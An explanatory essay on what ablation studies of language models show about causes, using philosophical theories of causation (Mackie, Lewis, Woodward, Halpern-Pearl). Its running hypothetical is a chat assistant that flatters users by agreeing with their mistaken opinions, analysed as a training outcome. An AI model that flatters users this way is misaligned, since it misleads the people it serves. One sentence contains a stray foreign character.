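# Reading ablation studies as evidence of necessary causes in trained model behaviour

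## What is removed in an ablation study, and what is concluded

An ablation study is an experiment in which researchers remove one thing from a system, or from the process that produced it, and compare the system's behaviour with and without it. The word comes from biology, where it means the removal of part of an organism. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought it to computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had designed every part of these speech systems but could not easily work out how much each part added to overall performance, and removing a part was a way to find out. The method works only on systems that keep running when something is missing, because if every removal crashes the program, researchers cannot compare how much the parts contribute.

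Researchers now apply ablation to large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants. Such a network starts with billions of more or less random numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the network predicts text well. Nobody designs its inside part by part. Researchers can therefore remove something either from the training process or from the finished network, and either kind of removal can make a behaviour disappear. Saying that the missing thing caused the behaviour can mean several different things, and some of these claims are much stronger than others.

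### How a language model is trained

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the details of how it trains its models, which most developers do not. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models with up to 32 billion weights. The longest stage by far is pretraining, in which the network predicts each token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more likely. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. Midtraining followed, with 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text and a large share of mathematics, code, question answering and instructions, and then a stage on long documents.

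The result is a base model. It can continue any text but may not answer a question, so developers add post-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on the Olmo models, defines the usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of prompts and responses, still by predicting the next token. In preference training, it gets a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, and training shifts it towards the chosen kind. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. In one common variant, a rule-based program grades the answers, for instance by checking the final number in a mathematics problem.

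Each of these training stages draws on data sources. A data source is any part of the training text that researchers can identify and leave out, such as all academic PDFs, all documents on one subject, or every sentence with a certain grammatical construction. The recipe is everything that fixes a training run, including the data, the order of the stages, the model's size, the amount of computing, and the random seed (the number that determines the starting weights and the shuffling of the data).

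A finished model has capabilities, which are what it can do, and dispositions, which are what it tends to do. This follows the informal wording of *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which calls dispositions "propensities". The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's own safety assessment, defines the two in nearly the same way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates the need for both with a system that has excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate. Such a system will probably do worse at persuasion tasks, though not for lack of skill. The distinction matters for what an ablation measures, because a model that no longer flatters people in ordinary conversation may still write a good flattering letter on request.

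### Three kinds of removal

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a chat assistant that flatters its users. In each of 100 test conversations, a user states a mistaken opinion and asks what the assistant thinks, and the assistant agrees in 60 of them. The developers suspect that the flattery comes from forum text in the pretraining data, which consists of years of discussion threads in which people compliment each other's posts.

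The developers' most direct option is to retrain the model from the start without the forum text. When they do this and repeat the test, the second model agrees in only 3 conversations out of 100. They try to keep the rest of the recipe fixed, but that is never quite possible. If forum text made up a twentieth of the data, they have to choose between training the second model on a twentieth less text and filling the gap with more of something else.

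*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on language models for Portuguese, describes a comparison of this kind. Its developers trained four models of 1.5 billion weights with the same architecture and training settings on four different data mixtures, and the mixtures of educational text clearly beat the non-educational one. Together, the four runs of these small models took 184 billion tokens and about 1.65 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model occupied 1,024 graphics processors for about 56 days, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. Testing ten data sources at that scale, one at a time, would cost most of that amount ten times over. Removing a late stage is cheaper, because developers can restart from a saved copy of the model, and post-training took only about nine of the 56 days.

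Developers usually run these experiments with smaller models and less data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such runs, in which half the data comes from an established mixture and half from the source under test. Developers call this an ablation too, although the source is added and replaces other text. Small models score no better than chance on some tasks, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, so their performance on those tasks cannot get worse when a useful source is removed.

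A second approach, a family of methods called training data attribution, is to estimate what retraining would show without doing it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as finding the examples responsible for a behaviour, with the prediction that a model trained without them would no longer show it. One well-known technique, the influence function, starts from the finished weights and estimates how they would shift if a single training example counted slightly more, and how that shift would change the response to a given prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, gives the derivation. The technique requires a large calculation but no new training run.

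In the flattery case, such a method might rank forum threads highest for a gushing reply. The developers would then have a prediction about a model that has not been trained. The calculation approximates behaviour near the model they already have, so it is most reliable for small changes, such as dropping one thread among millions, and less reliable for large ones, such as dropping all forum text. Checking the prediction requires retraining, which Yu and colleagues call computationally prohibitive for large models. They avoided this by fine-tuning a model of modest size on made-up facts, so that they knew in advance which documents had taught it each fact.

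The third kind of removal is done inside the trained model, without changing how it was trained. A component is a part of the trained network, such as a single neuron, an attention head (a unit that carries information from one position in the text to another) or a direction in the space of the network's internal signals. A circuit is a set of connected components that, according to the researchers who describe it, carry out a task together. In a knockout, researchers run the model on a prompt, replace one component's output with a reference value, and let the rest of the computation run normally. The reference value may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another prompt.

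Barez and colleagues turn the result into a "necessity score":

necessity = 1 − (average behaviour score after the knockout ÷ average behaviour score of the intact model)

If the developers knock out one attention head and the assistant's agreement falls from 60 conversations in 100 to 15, the score is 1 − 15/60, or 0.75. Each knockout requires one more pass through the test conversations, so they can test thousands of components with less compute than one retraining run. The knockout leaves the trained weights unchanged, and the rest of the network developed with that head in place. A model retrained without forum text, by contrast, can develop differently throughout training. The knockout is therefore evidence about how this model produces flattery now, while retraining is evidence about what in the training process led to a model that flatters.

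### Four conclusions from one result

Go back to the retrained assistant, which agrees with mistaken users 3 times in 100 where the original agreed 60 times. The developers might write any of these sentences in their report:

1. The forum text made a difference to flattery in this recipe.
2. The forum text is a cause of the flattery.
3. Flattery cannot arise without forum text.
4. The flattery comes from the forum text.

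They sound like one finding in four degrees of confidence. They are four claims, and one can be true while another is false.

The first is a comparison between two models. It depends on everything the developers held fixed, and it implies nothing about a company that uses a different training recipe. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can also behave differently, so a careful team would train several models of each kind.

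The second is about how the original model came to flatter, and it can differ from the first in either direction. Perhaps the developers replaced the forum text with encyclopaedia articles, whose dry tone trained the flattery away, and any other filler would have left it intact. The swap then made a difference even though the forum text had contributed nothing. Or perhaps the forum text did produce the flattery, but gushing product reviews would have produced it anyway. Removing the forum text would then make no difference, though many people would still call it the cause. Philosophers call such cases redundant causation.

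With the third sentence the developers make a claim about every recipe, including all those that nobody has run. A rival company might use no forum text at all, hire raters who like to hear that they are right, and end up with an assistant just as flattering. That would refute the third sentence and leave the first two standing. (The philosopher J. L. Mackie had a name, INUS condition, for a factor that one combination of conditions needs in order to work while other combinations manage without it.)

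The fourth credits the behaviour to one of many contributors. Researchers call this sort of flattery sycophancy, and Barez and colleagues write that it arises mainly during post-training and because of it. Suppose this is also true of the invented assistant. It learned from forum text how people please one another in writing, and preference training then rewarded it for doing so. If neither ingredient has any effect without the other, removing either one ends the flattery. A team that cut the forum text would report that flattery comes from the pretraining data, a team that cut the preference stage would report that it comes from preference training, and their evidence would be equally good. Both ingredients can contribute to the flattery, but they cannot both be its only source.

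Published interpretability research has similarly loose wording. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the kind of evidence behind each. By their count, roughly half can be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. In a typical case, ablating a circuit changes the output on the tested prompts, and the researchers report finding "the" circuit for the behaviour. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use without meaning to make a causal claim. Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings.

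Lin and Liu (2026), in a separate paper also titled *Position*, looked more specifically for a section that states the assumptions under which a causal claim would follow from the experiment. None of the ten papers they examined had one. The audit is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because they chose those ten by hand and the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details for a further thirty. It does show that well-known papers have omitted such a section. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns more bluntly that ablating a head is "not self-certifying evidence of a specific causal role".

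The third conclusion is that forum text is necessary for flattery. In an appendix on causal inference, Barez and colleagues define a component S as necessary for a behaviour B if "Remove S ⇒ B disappears", and they give ablation as the test. The developers' result seems to meet that definition, but they observed only one recipe, with forum text and then without it. In logic, S is necessary for B only if B never occurs without S. In the body of the survey, Barez and colleagues use a weaker standard, counting a circuit as necessary if removing it merely degrades the behaviour. They add that strict necessity is often hard to achieve, partly because many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways.

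## Mackie's INUS conditions and what a successful removal proves

Investigators often name the cause of an event while knowing that something else could have brought it about. In *Causes and Conditions*, J. L. Mackie (1965) asks what they mean by this, using the example of a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short circuit. The experts do not claim that the short circuit was necessary, because they know an overturned oil stove could have set the same house alight. They do not claim that it was sufficient either, because a short circuit starts no fire if nothing nearby will burn or if there is a good, well-placed sprinkler.

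On Mackie's account, saying that a short circuit caused a fire means that it belonged to a set of conditions, such as nearby flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, that together were enough to start the fire. Without the short circuit, the rest of the set would not have started one. Other sets of conditions could have, but none of them was complete that day. The short circuit was therefore an insufficient but necessary part of a set that was itself unnecessary but sufficient, and the initials of those four adjectives give the term INUS condition.

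### The formula and its four clauses

Write P for the effect and A for the suspected cause. Mackie's analysis then has this form:

P occurs exactly when (A and X) or Y

X stands for the other conditions in A's set, and Y for all the alternative sets. "A and X" is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that its members together produce the effect, but not if any one of them is missing. A is an INUS condition of P if the formula holds for some X and some Y, and neither A nor X is enough alone. An investigator can know that such an X and Y exist without being able to list them. Mackie thinks most causal knowledge is "gappy" in this way. People know that sweets cause tooth decay, although some teeth resist sweets and others decay without them, and nobody can list all the conditions.

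For the assistant that flatters its users, A might be the forum text in the pretraining data, and X the preference training that rewarded pleasing answers. Y would cover every other way of producing a flattering assistant, such as hiring raters who prefer answers that agree with them.

In the definition, "necessary" means only that X is not sufficient without A. Mackie allows that some other factor K might replace A, so that "K and X" is a second sufficient set. For example, product reviews might combine with the same preference training to produce the same flattery.

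Mackie also relativises every causal claim to a "causal field", the part of the situation that the person asking takes for granted. If a man develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation, the radiation may explain why he has it now and did not have it before. It cannot explain why he has it when other men with the same exposure do not, because everyone in that comparison was exposed. Mackie's later book, *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), calls the field "a background against which the causing goes on" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation*, 2021). A team that asks why its assistant flatters when other assistants with the same pretraining do not has put the forum text into the field, so the answer may lie in the preference stage or elsewhere, but it cannot be the forum text.

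With the field in place, Mackie reads "A caused P" as usually making four claims:

1. A is at least an INUS condition of P in this field. ("At least" allows for the cases where A is enough alone, or where there are no alternative sets.)
2. A was present on this occasion.
3. The other members of A's set, the X, were present too.
4. Every sufficient set that does not include A was absent, meaning that at least one of its members was missing.

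### What follows when the behaviour disappears

John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843) describes the "method of difference", the reasoning behind most controlled experiments. The method compares a case where an effect occurs with a case where it does not, when the two differ in only one factor. Mill concluded that this factor is the cause or an indispensable part of it. Mackie supplies a proof of this conclusion, which applies directly to developers who retrain their assistant without forum text and see its agreement with mistaken users fall from 60 conversations in 100 to 3.

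The proof needs two assumptions. Flattery must have some condition that is both necessary and sufficient for it in the field, however long and complicated, which one can write as a list of alternative sets. And the two training runs must agree on every factor that could matter, apart from the forum text. The rest is deduction:

1. The second model does not flatter. So no sufficient set was complete in its recipe.
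2. Take any sufficient set that does not include forum text. The two recipes agree on all the members of that set, so it was incomplete in the first recipe as well. (If the set requires the absence of forum text, it was incomplete in the first recipe for that reason.)
3. The first model does flatter. So at least one sufficient set was complete in its recipe.
4. By step 2, that set must include forum text.

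All four clauses follow. Forum text is at least an INUS condition of flattery, it was present, its partners were present, and no rival set was complete. The second run also shows that the partners were not enough without it. Under the two assumptions, then, the developers may call the forum text both a difference-maker in this recipe and a cause of the flattery. Success even rules out a backup that would have stepped in once the forum text was gone, because step 1 covers such a backup too. (A removal that changes nothing is much harder to read, since a backup or a second complete set may be hiding a real cause.)

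A successful removal does not show that the shared factors are irrelevant, and preference training may matter just as much as forum text. It also does not show how the cause worked. Mackie gives the example of a cricketer who is both wicket-keeper and a good batsman. He is injured, so he does not bat, and his substitute behind the wicket drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match. The team would have won without the injury, which caused the defeat by two routes at once. Forum text could likewise teach the assistant to flatter and also bias the reward model (a second network that scores answers during training) towards flattering answers, if the developers built that network from the same pretrained weights.

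The proof also treats flattery as either present or absent, while the developers measured a rate. They can set a threshold, say agreement in 30 conversations out of 100, but the verdict may then depend on where they set it. Mackie's treatment of effects that come in degrees avoids this problem. If the effect varies when one factor varies and everything else stays constant, that factor is at least a partial cause. The 3 remaining agreements show that something else also contributes a little.

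The second assumption is the most likely to fail. Mackie acknowledges that lengthening the list of factors that might matter makes it harder to maintain that the two cases agree on all of them, while shortening it makes it less plausible that nothing has been left out. Suppose the fire investigators build a copy of the house without the short circuit but also install a sprinkler. If the copy does not burn, they cannot tell which change saved it. In the retraining experiment, encyclopaedia articles used as filler would likewise be a second difference, and they could themselves prevent the behaviour being studied.

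Mackie shows that when an experiment has several differences, the same four steps still prove that the cause lies somewhere among them, and further experiments can narrow it down. People could discover in this way that drinking wine causes drunkenness, and only later that the alcohol in the wine does. The developers could train a third model, filling the gap with more of the existing web text. If flattery stays low, the encyclopaedia articles did not cause the drop.

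Unnoticed differences between the training sets are a more serious problem. Suppose the filter that removed the forum threads also removed customer-service transcripts from the same websites. Two more runs could expose this by showing that a model trained with the threads but without the transcripts does not flatter, while a model trained with the transcripts but without the threads does. Mackie works through exactly this pattern and concludes that it removes all the reason the first experiment gave for believing the original claim, but does not strictly refute the claim, since forum text could still belong to some other sufficient set.

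Runs also differ by chance. Keeping the same random seed does not fully prevent this, because removing some documents changes the order in which the model sees the others. Repetition helps, as Mackie explains with litmus paper. If one strip turns red when dipped in a liquid, some unnoticed change may have happened at the same moment, but a string of such coincidences becomes hard to believe as strip after strip turns red. Training on several seeds with the forum text and several without it likewise makes chance a less plausible explanation for a difference in behaviour. Repetition cannot rule out a difference that recurs in every comparison, such as the transcripts.

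### Three strengths of "necessary"

Suppose flattery arises only when forum text is combined with preference training. Alternatively, suppose product reviews combined with preference training would also produce it, but the company's data contain no product reviews. In both cases the developers see 60 agreements before they remove the forum text and 3 after. They therefore cannot tell from this experiment whether forum text is necessary for flattery, as in the first case, or replaceable by product reviews, as in the second.

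The experiment supports necessity in the circumstances, which Mackie's 1974 book places at the centre of the ordinary idea of causation. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* explains that this means two distinct events both occurred, and in the circumstances the second would not have occurred without the first. For a trained model, the circumstances are the background conditions, which include everything the developers held fixed, from the other data sources to the size of the model. The removal test that Barez and colleagues give establishes necessity only in this sense.

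A stronger claim is that forum text is necessary within a stated range of recipes, meaning that every recipe in the range that produces a flattering model includes forum text. The range might be all recipes that use public web text, a model of a certain size and preference training with paid raters. One removal compares only two recipes in the range. To support the claim, researchers have to try to produce flattery without forum text by varying the other ingredients, and fail. A single flattering model trained within the range without forum text refutes the claim. The claim is more informative when the range is wider, and no one can check it if the paper doesn't state the range.

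The strongest claim is that a cause is necessary without restriction. Mackie's example, at least for human beings, is the yellow fever virus. Injection of the virus is not sufficient for the disease, because some people are immune, but every set of conditions that produces yellow fever includes it. Mackie observes that English speakers mark this difference by calling the virus *the* cause of yellow fever, while saying only that eating sweets causes tooth decay. The claim about the virus rests on many cases and an understanding of how the disease works, and no experiment on a single patient could establish it. Claims of this kind about training data would need a comparable theory of how models acquire behaviours. It is hard to think of a claim with such support, apart from trivial ones, such as that a network trained without any language will not produce compliments.

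### Why an experiment supports more than a regularity does

A researcher might survey 40 published assistants and find that all of those trained on forum text flatter users and none of the others do. But the companies that buy forum text might also hire the same firm of raters, who reward flattery. The survey results would be the same whether the text or the raters caused the flattery.

The philosopher James Woodward explains what an experiment adds in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his view, interventionism, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while other relevant variables stay fixed. The intervention must set X so that it no longer depends on whatever normally determines it, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with other causes of Y. For example, if a developer tosses a coin to decide which training runs receive forum text, the coin breaks any link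 between the text and the choice of raters. Mackie had similarly argued in 1965 that if one can randomise A and its connection with B persists, then B did not cause A, and no common cause produced both.

In data ablations, the hard condition to meet is that the intervention affects the behaviour only through X. Replacing the removed data with filler text, or shortening the training run, can also affect the behaviour in ways that don't involve X.

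Baumgartner, in *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, objects that the notion of an intervention presupposes causation and so cannot explain what causation is. Woodward accepts that his account does not reduce causation to anything more basic, but replies that one can still test whether X causes Y without assuming the answer, by relying on knowledge of other causal relations. The developers can run such a test because they know that their edit to the data files changed what the model trained on.

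Mackie's own analysis runs into trouble without some idea of this kind. The best-known counterexample, which Mackie raised in 1974 and which goes back to Bertrand Russell, concerns factory hooters. At five o'clock the hooters sound in Manchester, and a moment later workers in London stop work. Nobody thinks that the Manchester hooters send the Londoners home. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, though, the hooters satisfy the definition of an INUS condition. In slightly simplified form:

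Manchester hooters sound exactly when (five o'clock and M) or D

London workers stop exactly when (five o'clock and L) or B

M and L are the local conditions needed in each city, and D and B are any other triggers, such as a fire alarm. Suppose the Manchester hooters sound and D is absent. Then it must be five o'clock, and if L also holds, the London workers will stop. So "Manchester hooters, no D, and L" is a sufficient set for the London workers' stopping, and it is no longer sufficient without the hooters. Mackie's fourth clause disqualifies the hooters, because "five o'clock and L" was a complete set that did not include them. But it also disqualifies five o'clock, because the set with the hooters does not include the hour, so the clause does not help.

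An actual removal avoids the problem. If somebody disconnects the Manchester hooters just before five, the Londoners still go home, since "five o'clock and L" is still complete, so the four-step proof cannot begin. But this works only if the removal leaves the hour unchanged. At three o'clock the hooters are silent and the Londoners are at their desks, but that comparison changes the hour as well as the hooters. Developers can make the same mistake if, for example, preference training makes an assistant both flatter and use exclamation marks. If they remove the exclamation marks by skipping preference training, the flattery goes too, and they might conclude that enthusiastic punctuation produces flattery. The flattery would remain if they only deleted the exclamation marks from the assistant's output.

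Philosophers have also tried to repair the theory itself, which matters for anyone who can only survey finished models and cannot retrain them. Baumgartner, who builds on work by Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May, requires that the list of alternative sets, like each set on it, contain nothing superfluous. Whenever "Manchester hooters, no D, and L" is complete, so is "five o'clock and L", but the reverse is false because the hooters may break down at five. One can therefore strike the set with the hooters, and the list still covers every occasion on which the Londoners stop. This repair works only if five o'clock is on the list. An observer who has never thought of the clock will keep the hooters, so Baumgartner counts a factor as a cause only if it stays on the list however many further factors one adds. In *Boolean Difference-Making*, Baumgartner and Falk later argued that this approach still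 missed some redundancies, which show up only in the structure as a whole.

In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) redefines "sufficient". A set of conditions is causally sufficient, in Strevens's sense, only if every member describes something that had a causal influence on the effect, or a law or background condition that such an influence needs. Strevens's version of the hooters example is set in Istanbul, where horns sound at the same moment on both shores of the Bosphorus and soldiers assemble on each side. The sound does not carry across the water, so the horn on one shore has no influence on the soldiers on the other and cannot belong to a causally sufficient set for their assembling.

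Andreas and Günther (2024), in *A Lewisian regularity theory*, instead restrict the direction of inference. The argument about the hooters works only by inferring backwards, from the sound to the hour. In their formalism, each law runs from causes to an effect. To see what follows from the hooters sounding, one adds the fact that they sounded and deletes the law that normally determines whether they sound. One can then infer nothing about the time of day, and therefore nothing about London. The deletion resembles Woodward's intervention, except that Andreas and Günther add only facts that are true.

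Each repair relies on a further assumption. Strevens takes facts about causal influence for granted, and Andreas and Günther take the direction of the laws as given and acknowledge that their theory is not reductive. Baumgartner tries to avoid such assumptions but needs a list of factors that later discoveries will not overturn. A researcher who has only a survey of published models rarely has grounds for any of these assumptions. Developers who retrain a model know the direction of causation because they made the change themselves.

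### Enabling conditions and "the" source

If the developers remove all English text from the training data, the assistant stops flattering English-speaking users. The removal can be a good intervention, and all four of Mackie's clauses hold, so English text is at least an INUS condition of the flattery. Yet a report that traced the flattery to English text would seem absurd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case about a president's death. He could not have died if his grandmother had not given birth to his mother, but nobody calls that birth the cause of his death. Philosophers call such factors enabling conditions.

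One remedy is to move English text into the causal field. The question then becomes why this assistant flatters when other English-speaking assistants do not, so English text can no longer be the answer. Mackie admits that the choice between treating a feature as part of the field and treating it as a possible cause is largely arbitrary. The remedy therefore reflects what the developers wanted to know, without giving them an independent reason to ask that question.

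Developers can do better by distinguishing capabilities from dispositions. Suppose the model trained without English text answers all 100 test prompts with gibberish, so it never agrees with the mistaken user. The model trained without forum text agrees 3 times and politely corrects the user 97 times. Their agreement scores are almost the same, but the first model has lost the ability to converse, while the second can converse and tends to correct the user. Developers who count only agreements will miss this difference. They should also count corrections and check that the model still works on unrelated questions.

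In a 2010 paper on causation in biology, Woodward proposed a more general way to distinguish between causes. One of its central notions is specificity. A radio plays nothing when its power switch is off, so the switch is a cause of what one hears. The tuning dial is also a cause, but a more specific one, because its many positions correspond to many different stations. In a second sense, a cause is specific if it affects few things other than the effect in question. Woodward also discusses stability, the extent to which a causal relation still holds when background conditions change.

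All three can be measured for training data, though this takes more training runs. The developers could train models with none, a quarter, half and all of the forum text. If agreement rises from 3 to 20, 40 and 60 conversations in 100, the amount of forum text controls how often the assistant agrees. They could also swap cooking forums for gardening forums and see whether the assistant now flatters gardeners more than cooks. They could test arithmetic and translation, which should hardly change when forum text is removed but would collapse if English text were removed. Finally, they could repeat the removal with a different model size or a different preference stage. The effect of removing English text would probably be very stable, since no change of model size lets an assistant converse in a language it has never seen. Stability alone therefore doesn't show that one has found the source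 of a behaviour.

Philosophers have long disputed whether any of this entitles someone to pick out *the* cause. Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that people choose one member for their own purposes. Mackie partly agrees, calling it "quite arbitrary" to rank equally indispensable members as main and secondary. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote about responsibility in court, thought that ordinary judgement follows real distinctions and picks out deliberate human acts and departures from the normal course of things. On their view, oxygen is not a cause of a house fire, but it could be a cause of a fire in a laboratory that is supposed to exclude it. The philosopher of biology C. Kenneth Waters looks for an objective basis in actual variation. In a stated population, the factor that matters is the one that differs between members and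 accounts for their different outcomes. Forum text could be that factor among assistants that all learned English and went through the same preference training, but not among assistants with the same pretraining and different raters.

Waters's proposal suits training experiments best, because it bases the choice on something readers can check. A team that calls forum text the source of flattery should state which population of models it has in mind, give evidence that forum text varies in that population and that flattery varies with it, and compare forum text with the other candidates. The comparison may show that there is no single source. If forum text and preference training have no effect without each other, no experiment can divide the 57 lost agreements between them.

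## Redundant causes and what a failed removal leaves open

Suppose that removing the forum text changes nothing, and the retrained assistant agrees with mistaken users in 60 conversations out of 100, just as the original did. If the filter caught all the forum text and the test is sensitive enough, this result shows that forum text was not necessary for the flattery, either in these circumstances or in any range of recipes that includes the second run. It leaves open whether forum text played a part in how the original assistant came to flatter. The count would be the same if forum text had no effect, if product reviews in the same data produced the same habit, or if preference training took over in the second run.

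### Two stones and one bottle

Philosophers discuss such cases with an example due to Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle with perfect aim. In one version, a case of overdetermination, the two stones strike at the same instant, each hard enough to break the glass. In the other, a case of preemption, Suzy's stone arrives first, and Billy's, the backup, flies through the place where the bottle used to be. Nearly everyone agrees that in the second version Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. Opinions differ about the first, although David Lewis, whose work shaped this debate, insists in *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) that the two throws have an equal claim to be causes, so either both are or neither is.

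If forum text and product reviews both taught the assistant to flatter users at the same time, the流 flattery would be overdetermined. It would be a case of preemption if the forum text had already taught the assistant to flatter users before preference training began. The raters would like the flattering answers, so preference training would have nothing left to change. Without the forum text, the same raters would have rewarded the first few flattering answers until the assistant flattered everyone.

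Removals alone can't distinguish the two versions. If either child throws alone, the bottle breaks, and if neither throws, it stays whole, whichever stone would have arrived first. Seeing the difference requires watching the stones in flight. Developers can do something similar by testing a copy of the model saved in each run just before preference training. If the copy from the original run already agrees 60 times, but the copy from the run without forum text agrees only 3 times, preference training was a backup that took effect only in the second run.

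### Lewis's chains

Courts commonly ask whether a harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's act. Halpern (2015) points out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that this test fails for Suzy, since the bottle would have shattered without her throw. An ablation is an experimental but-for test, and it fails in the same cases.

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, starts from the same idea. An event e causally depends on an event c if e would not have occurred without c. Dependence is enough for causation, but Lewis requires only a chain of events from c to e in which each event depends on the one before.

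The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates the benefit of tracing dependence step by step with an example of two assassins. The first shoots a dictator, and the second, who was ready to shoot, sees the first pull the trigger and holds back. The death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim, because the second would have fired. But the bullet's being in mid-air does depend on the first assassin's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has given up. These two steps form a chain from the first assassin to the death, and no such chain starts from the second.

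Lewis's argument depends on imagining away only the bullet and holding the past fixed. If we also imagined that the first assassin had never fired, the second would have fired and the chain would break. A knockout likewise leaves everything earlier in the computation unchanged.

Chains of dependence do not solve Suzy's case. If her stone vanished in mid-air, Billy's would still break the bottle, because nothing stops his throw from succeeding until the bottle is already in pieces. Lewis called this late preemption, and according to Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, it made him abandon his original analysis.

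If a slightly later shattering counts as a different shattering, then the actual one did depend on Suzy, because Billy's stone would have produced its shattering a fraction of a second later. Lewis considered this view in 1986 and thought it made too many things causes. Suppose a man eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The full stomach slows the poison, so he dies slightly later than he otherwise would have, and on this view the dinner is a cause of his death. Applied to training data, the view would make almost every document a cause of every behaviour, because leaving out almost any document will change the wording of some answer somewhere.

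### Lewis's second theory

In *Causation as Influence* (2000), Lewis began asking when and how the effect would have occurred, as well as whether it would have. An event c influences an event e if a substantial range of slightly different versions of c would have led to different versions of e. Lewis then defines causation as a chain of influence. If Suzy had thrown a lighter stone, or thrown a little sooner, the bottle would have shattered differently. Similar changes to Billy's throw would have made practically no difference.

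The theory also covers a case that Lewis's earlier repairs could not handle. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer when orders conflict, advance. Both orders reach them, and nothing may have interrupted the effect of the sergeant's order. Yet a different order from the major would have changed what the soldiers did, while a different order from the sergeant would not.

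Developers could borrow the idea by replacing the usual compliments in the forum threads with an odd one, such as "sterling point", before training. If the assistant then tells users they have made a sterling point, the forum text is influencing its flattery, even though removing that text would leave the count at 60.

But an event can influence another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example by Jonathan Bennett in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when and how the forest burns, but most people would deny that it caused the fire. In the same way, forum text might supply the phrase "sterling point" to an assistant that learned to flatter from product reviews. Billy's throw is also a problem for the theory. Had he thrown much earlier, his stone would have arrived first, so his throw has some influence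 on the shattering. Lewis has to say that this alteration is too distant from what happened to count, and he then needs a way to measure distance.

### Each stone, the pair, or neither

When the stones strike together, neither child's throw passes the but-for test. Neither meets Mackie's fourth clause either, since the other stone completes a rival sufficient set. Each throw is still an INUS condition, but neither caused the shattering in Mackie's full sense. The obvious objection is that a broken bottle must have a cause.

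In 1973, Lewis declined to choose among the verdicts because he had no firm opinion for a theory to match. In 1986, he proposed that the two throws make up a larger event. Without that event, the bottle would not have broken, so it is a cause even if neither throw is.

The legal scholar Richard Wright defended the view that each is a cause. Suppose two people independently light fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough. Under the but-for test, both escape liability because the other's fire would have burned the house down anyway. Under Wright's NESS test, published in 1985, an act is a cause if it was a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set of conditions that were actually present. Suzy's throw, her good aim and the intact bottle are together sufficient for the bottle to break, even with Billy's throw left out of the set. Without her throw, the remaining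 conditions in the set are not sufficient, so her throw is a cause. The same reasoning makes Billy's throw a cause. The test is close to Mackie's analysis without the fourth clause.

The test has more difficulty when Suzy's stone arrives first, because Billy's throw and his good aim seem to belong to a sufficient set too. A defender of the test can reply that the set must also include an intact bottle when Billy's stone arrives, and the bottle was already broken by then. That is a good reply, but it depends on knowing how the events unfolded, and developers who have only the two final scores don't know that.

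Lewis describes another argument that each is a cause, which he credits to Martin Bunzl. In realistic cases, overdetermining causes often produce some intermediate event together. For example, two stones that land at once strike a harder blow than one. That blow depends on both throws, and the shattering depends on the blow, so a chain of dependence connects each throw to the shattering. This argument requires imagining the double blow gone altogether, not replaced by the weaker blow of a single stone. Lewis accepts this assumption and thinks that cases without such an intermediate event need perfectly sharp thresholds, which are rare in nature.

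Bunzl's observation is useful in practice. An assistant trained on both forum text and product reviews may begin to flatter earlier in training than one trained on either alone, or assign a higher probability to the flattering answer. A test that only counts how often the assistant agrees with users can miss both differences. Developers who find no change in that count should therefore check for both before calling a source redundant.

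### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, proposed to settle such questions with equations. Each event gets a variable, equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and each equation gives one variable's value in terms of others. When the stones strike together, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws or Billy throws:

shatters = Suzy throws OR Billy throws

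Under their original definition, from 2001, one checks a suspected cause in four steps:

1. Confirm that the suspected cause and the effect both happened.
2. Set some of the other variables to any values, including values they did not actually have. With these settings in place, switching off the suspected cause must remove the effect.
3. Switch the suspected cause back on and keep the settings. The effect must return, and it must remain when one restores any of the untouched variables to their actual values.
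4. Confirm that the suspected cause contains nothing superfluous. (Otherwise "Suzy threw and sneezed" would be a cause.)

To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we set Billy's throw to 0. The bottle then breaks if she throws and stays whole if she does not, so her throw is a cause. By symmetry, so is Billy's.

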